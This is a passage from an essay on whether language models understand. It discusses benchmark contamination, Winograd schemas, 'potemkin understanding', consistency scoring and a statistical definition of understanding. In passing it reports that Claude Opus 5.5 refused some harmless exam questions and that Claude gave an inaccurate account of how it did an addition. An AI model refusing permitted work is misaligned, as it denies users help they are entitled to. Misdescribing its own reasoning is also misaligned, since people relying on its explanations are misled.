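Language models are not lookup tables on this scale, or even on a much smaller one. They write sentences that appear nowhere in their training text, and their memory is limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained models on random data, which contain no patterns to learn, and found that the models could store about 3.6 bits per weight. The largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. If the same figure holds at that size, the model could store only about an eighth of a bit per training token.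 Morris and colleagues also found that models trained on text memorize until their capacity is full and then begin to generalize.

A model can still memorize the few passages that matter for a particular exam. Millière and Buckner therefore suggest treating Block's machine as a null hypothesis, one that researchers should try to rule out with evidence.

### How a test can mislead

The simplest way for a test to fail is contamination, meaning the test questions were in the model's training text. Millière and Buckner compare this to a student who finds the answer key online. A score from such a test may show only memorization.

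A model can also succeed on new questions by using shallow cues, as the history of Winograd schemas shows. In 2011 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed them as a replacement for Turing's test. They follow an example Terry Winograd published in 1972: "The city councilmen refused the demonstrators a permit because they feared violence." "They" means the councilmen, but it means the demonstrators if "feared" is changed to "advocated". Since only one word changes, Levesque thought a program would need some common sense to get both versions right.

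At a contest in 2016, the best program answered 58% of Winograd schema questions correctly. By 2019, language models were getting about 90% right, yet few researchers concluded that the models had common sense. The wording of some schemas gave away the answer. Levesque had warned against sentences like "The race car zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast." Race cars and speed often appear together in text, so a program could pick the right answer from that association alone. Many of the schemas had also been on the internet for years.

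Failures can also mislead. GPT-3 received the number 940 as one token but 941 as two, "9" and "41". Millière and Buckner think such quirks explain much of the trouble language models had with longer sums. A student who saw numbers split this way might also do badly, even if she understood addition.

Researchers can reduce all three problems by writing new questions and varying one detail at a time. Those with access to the model can also look for the mechanism that produced an answer. But even a new, carefully controlled test relies on an assumption about the test-taker.

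### Exams made for people

A medical exam has a few hundred questions, and people treat a good score as evidence that the candidate could answer thousands of others. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) explains why this works for people. There are countless ways to misunderstand a concept, but people misunderstand it in only a few predictable ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables instead of 5, 7 and 5 will get haikus wrong in the same way every time, so a couple of questions will catch the mistake.

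Mancoridis and colleagues make this precise. An interpretation f of a concept labels every relevant statement or example as valid or invalid. Let f* be the correct interpretation, and let H be the set of interpretations that people might have. A set of questions S is a keystone if, for every f in H,

f agrees with f* on all of S ⟹ f = f*

and no smaller set would do. A person who gets a keystone right must therefore understand the concept. The same inference is safe for language models if they misunderstand concepts only in the ways people do. If they have other ways, a model can answer every keystone question correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages of Russian legend.

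Their first example is GPT-4o, which correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. It then filled a gap in a poem with a word that didn't rhyme, and said so when asked.

To find out how common this is, they chose 32 concepts: 12 from literature (such as the haiku), 9 from game theory, and 11 psychological biases (such as the sunk cost fallacy). Seven models defined each concept, and 94.2% of the definitions were correct. The models then had to use the concepts they had defined correctly by classifying examples, generating new ones under certain constraints, and editing examples so that they did or didn't fit the concept.

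| Task | Published "potemkin rate" | Share of answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | 0.55 | about 28% |
| Generate | 0.40 | 40% |
| Edit | 0.40 | 40% |

The two columns differ for classification because Mancoridis and colleagues doubled the error rate on that task. They did this so that 1 would mean guessing, since a model that guesses "yes" or "no" is wrong half the time. One critic objected that the doubling inflates the results and halved every figure to correct for it. The objection is reasonable for classification, since many readers will take 0.55 to mean that models were wrong more than half the time. But the other two figures were never doubled, so halving them understates the models' errors.

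The more serious criticism is that students often memorize a definition and then can't apply it, so a correct definition isn't a keystone for people either. Mancoridis and colleagues didn't give people the same tasks, but they showed examples of errors that, in their view, nobody who understood the concept would make. They also tried a stricter exam that required several correct classifications as well as the definition, and models that passed it did only modestly better on further questions. This answers part of the objection, but without a human score we can't tell how much of the 28% or the 40% is peculiar to models.

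Some of the tasks would be hard for anyone. In one, a model had to write a game with a three-by-three payoff table and a specified number of Pareto-optimal outcomes (outcomes that can't be improved for one player without hurting the other). In another, it had to decide whether a post on a Reddit forum about overreacting showed a particular bias, and the official answer was the majority vote of three psychologists. Scores varied with the task. Gemini 2.0 failed every time it had to generate an example in game theory, while Claude 3.5 never failed to generate an example of a bias. Gemini's failures may come partly from having to satisfy several constraints at once rather than from a poor grasp of the concept.

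A second experiment relies less on comparing models with people. Models wrote examples and counterexamples of each concept, then judged them in a separate conversation. GPT-4o's judgments contradicted its original labels about 32% of the time, compared with less than 2% for the reasoning model o3-mini. In a harder version, models wrote new questions about a concept, answered them and graded the answers. One model correctly worked out that two people were third cousins, then marked its answer wrong. In this version, o3-mini lost its advantage, with about 33% of its grades wrong compared with about 23% for GPT-4o.

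All these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the rates shouldn't be applied to current ones. The argument about exams doesn't depend on the rates, though.

### Getting easy questions right every time

Current models do much better on simple tasks, but they still make mistakes. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions came in families of four, which tested the same skill with different details. Each model answered every question six times.

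If c of the six answers to a question are right, the chance that one of them picked at random is right is c/6. The chance that four of them picked at random are all right is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. For a question that a model got right five times out of six, the first figure is 83% and the second is 5/15, or 33%. Multiplying the second figure across the four questions in a family gives the chance that all 16 answers are right. A model that got three questions right every time and the fourth five times out of six would therefore average 96% on single tries but score only 33% for the family.

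| | Right on a single try | All 16 answers right |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries and averaged 86% when all 16 answers had to be right. Some of the shortfall is unrelated to ability. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes refused harmless questions, and it would have scored 67.4% instead of 63.0% without those refusals.

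Requiring consistency removes most of the credit for lucky guesses. Someone who guesses on a question with four options is right 25% of the time, but right four times in a row only 0.4% of the time. The variations within a family also expose a model that can answer only one version of a question. But the stricter score combines inconsistent answers with consistently wrong ones. On average, about half the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong all six times.

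Most of the errors don't look like failures to understand. About 73% of the wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging where an arrow pointed, and a nearsighted person who miscounts objects still understands counting. When a model failed one question in a family, it was only slightly more likely to fail the others, whereas a model that lacked the underlying skill should have failed them together. Additional reasoning also helped much more with symbols than with pictures. Raising Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from low to high lifted its family score from 55.1% to 97.5% on mathematical and rule-following tasks, but only from 66.8% to 69.9% on vision.

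A smaller group of errors, about 8% of the wrong answers, is more worrying. In these, the model accepted a false premise or solved the well-known version of a puzzle when a crucial detail was different. Recommending losartan to the patient whose cough began a month before she took lisinopril is the same mistake.

Kelly and colleagues also provide some evidence for the concern Mancoridis and colleagues raised. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models almost always got right, and did well at counting objects in pictures, which was among the models' weakest tasks. An exam designed around people's weaknesses could easily miss a model's. The comparison is rough, because the people answered a larger set of questions than the models did, and the question writers had chosen only questions that some model had failed.

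The results also don't show that people are more reliable. Individual people answered 90.8% of the final set correctly without tools, but nobody tested them repeatedly. If their mistakes were independent, someone with that accuracy would get 16 answers in a row right only 21% of the time. People's mistakes would probably cluster on certain questions, as the models' did, so the true figure might be much higher.

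In the study by Kelly and colleagues, Anthropic's models expressed doubt or offered alternatives in 39% of the cases they got wrong, compared with 14% for Google's and 7% for OpenAI's. The study didn't count how often the models hedged when they were right, so this could mean that Anthropic's models are better at noticing their mistakes or just that they hedge more often. A model that hedged on everything would have no resolution.

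### A definition based on answers

Some researchers think that answering questions well is what understanding is. Leyton-Brown and Shoham (2024), in *Understanding Understanding*, begin with a subject, represented by a large set of questions and the chance that each one comes up. An agent understands the subject if it meets two conditions:

- Its average score is at least the passing grade, for example 0.7 out of 1.
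- Its chance of giving a ridiculous answer, one that scores 0, is below some tiny limit.

The agent can get some questions wrong, and it can say "I don't know", although that might itself be a ridiculous answer to 1 + 1. The second condition, on ridiculous answers, reflects how people judge one another. A colleague who is usually right but occasionally recommends treating a cough with shoe polish doesn't seem to understand medicine.

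Leyton-Brown and Shoham defend the definition with the philosopher Charles Peirce's principle that a concept's meaning lies entirely in its practical consequences. They consider talk of internal models too vague to apply rigorously. Under this definition, Block's machine would understand any subject its table covered. They could reply that no such table could exist for a large subject, but they would have to accept that the machine understood a small one, such as the capitals of countries.

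Nobody can ask every question in a large subject, so they work out how many random ones are enough. Suppose a hospital wants at least a 95% chance that a model will answer 100 questions about blood pressure drugs without a ridiculous answer. If r is the chance of a ridiculous answer to each question, the hospital needs

(1 − r)¹⁰⁰ ≥ 0.95

so r can be at most about 0.0513%, or 1 in 1,950. The hospital can't observe r directly, but it can ask n questions and see whether the model gets through them all without a ridiculous answer. If r were above the limit, the chance of this would be less than (1 − 0.000513)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when

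n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.000513) ≈ 5,840

After 5,840 answers without a ridiculous one, the hospital can therefore be 95% confident that the model meets its standard. If the model gives even a few ridiculous answers, the hospital needs to ask many more questions. With three, 10,000 questions wouldn't be enough, according to Leyton-Brown and Shoham's figures.

The average score is much easier to measure than the rate of ridiculous answers. A model that averages 0.9 on 1,000 questions almost certainly has a true average above 0.87. As a rule of thumb, Leyton-Brown and Shoham suggest using 1,000 questions to test whether a model meets the passing grade and 10,000 to test how often it gives ridiculous answers. If an expert charges $10 to judge each answer, the 10,000-question test costs $100,000, and the hospital has to repeat it whenever the developer retrains the model.

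An ignorant forecaster can pass the tests covered by Sandroni's theorem by choosing forecasts at random, but this fails here because experts score each answer on its merits. The guarantee still covers only questions drawn in the same proportions as those on the test. If questions about patients who were already coughing make up one in 10,000, a model could get every one of them ridiculously wrong and still pass.

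Confidence is useful under the second condition. Suppose a model gives ridiculous answers to 1% of questions, but its confidence is below 40% on all of those and on few others. It could say "I don't know" whenever its confidence was below 40%, and its average score would drop only slightly. This requires resolution, which calibration alone doesn't guarantee.

### Why an explanation can replace thousands of answers

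Teachers ask a few questions and add "explain your answer" instead of asking 5,840 questions. Leyton-Brown and Shoham argue that this works because a good explanation describes a procedure that also answers many questions the teacher didn't ask. For example, a student who shows how she multiplied 36 by 59 also shows how she would multiply most other numbers.

Suppose the hospital's model explains that it checks whether a drug blocks the enzyme, and that this procedure gives sensible answers to 80% of the questions in the subject. The hospital then needs to test only the other 20%. It can allow ridiculous answers to those at five times the original rate, about 0.256%, because they come up only a fifth as often. The number of clean answers it needs falls to

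ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − 0.00256) ≈ 1,170

so the explanation has saved about 4,670 questions.

This depends on two assumptions, which Leyton-Brown and Shoham acknowledge. The model must have used the procedure it described, and it must use that procedure reliably on every question the procedure covers. Claude did not meet the first when it said it had added 36 and 59 by carrying the 1 but had used another method. The models that defined concepts correctly and then misapplied them did not meet the second. If the hospital's model failed to use the procedure once in 1,000 times and gave a ridiculous answer each time, that alone would produce ridiculous answers to 0.08% of all questions, which is over the limit.

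The first assumption is also hard to reconcile with the rest of their view. They say that looking inside an agent adds nothing to what its answers show, but whether it used a certain procedure is a question about what happened inside it. They could treat the claim that it used the procedure as a prediction about future answers and check it by asking more questions. But then the explanation wouldn't reduce the number of questions needed until someone had tested it.

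Leyton-Brown and Shoham concluded in 2024 that language models didn't understand any nontrivial subject. In one of their examples, a conversation from November 2023, they told ChatGPT that event B happened during event A, and that event C started after A did and ended before B did. They then asked whether B or C started first. The information doesn't settle this, but ChatGPT gave two different answers, each with a confident explanation.

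That verdict needs new evidence. GPT-6.2 Astra gave wrong answers to about 2.2% of the questions in *Humanity's First Exam*, over 40 times the hospital's limit. *Humanity's First Exam* used questions on which a mistake would look absurd, but it also selected questions that models tended to get wrong, so this figure isn't an estimate of how often the model makes absurd mistakes about medicine or any other subject. Estimating that would require asking the model several thousand questions drawn at random from the subject.

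### Whether the bar keeps moving

Defenders of language models suspect that whatever a model can do will stop counting as understanding. Skeptics said that Turing's test measured only imitation after models passed it, and when models solved the Winograd schemas, skeptics said that the models had used shallow cues.

*A Failure of Expectation Calibration* (Weinberg, 2026) reports a study in which Yibo Meng and three colleagues followed 16 philosophy scholars for three years. They interviewed the scholars about AI and had them rate philosophical texts without knowing who or what had written them. The scholars first resisted the technology, then accepted it as a tool, and finally developed a principled criticism of it based on understanding, embodiment and responsibility. As they came to recognize how competent the systems were, they drew a sharper line around what they considered real philosophical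 thinking. But in the blind ratings, they credited the AI's texts with kinds of originality usually associated with human philosophers.

The unflattering interpretation is that the scholars changed their criteria to protect their profession. Meng and colleagues offer a kinder interpretation, that working with AI made the scholars reconsider what philosophy is and notice parts of it they had taken for granted, such as lived experience and a willingness to question one's own concepts. Weinberg suspects there is some truth in both.

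The study is too small to support strong conclusions about philosophers in general. Its two findings are compatible, because a reader can find a text original and still deny that whatever produced it understands anything. She would say the same of a reply from Block's machine, because its originality came from the programmers. Block published his argument in 1981, decades before any program could pass a serious version of the test, so skeptics who use it today haven't invented a new requirement to exclude models.

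There can also be good reasons to lower one's opinion of a test after a model passes it. Suppose that someone in 2011 thought it equally likely that a future program would or wouldn't have common sense. She expected a program with common sense to pass the Winograd test 95% of the time and one without it to pass 10% of the time. When a program passed, she should have become

0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.10) ≈ 90%

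sure that it had common sense. If she then learned that programs without common sense could pass 60% of the time by using word associations, the figure should have fallen to 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.60), or about 61%. She has moved the bar, but only because she found out something about the test. And she still ends up more confident than the 50% she started with, which skeptics sometimes forget.

The complaint is fairer when a skeptic can't name a way to pass the test without understanding, or when she counts every failure against the models and no success in their favor. If a wrong answer about aliskiren makes it less likely that a model understands the cough, a right answer has to make it at least a little more likely. Someone like Searle can avoid this conclusion by holding that no answer is evidence either way, but then he can't cite a model's mistakes as evidence that it doesn't understand.

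Before testing the doctor's model, a skeptic and a defender could agree on a set of invented drugs, how many answers the model has to get right, and which shortcuts the questions rule out. If the model passed and the skeptic still objected, she would have to identify a shortcut they had missed, and the two could write new questions to test for it.
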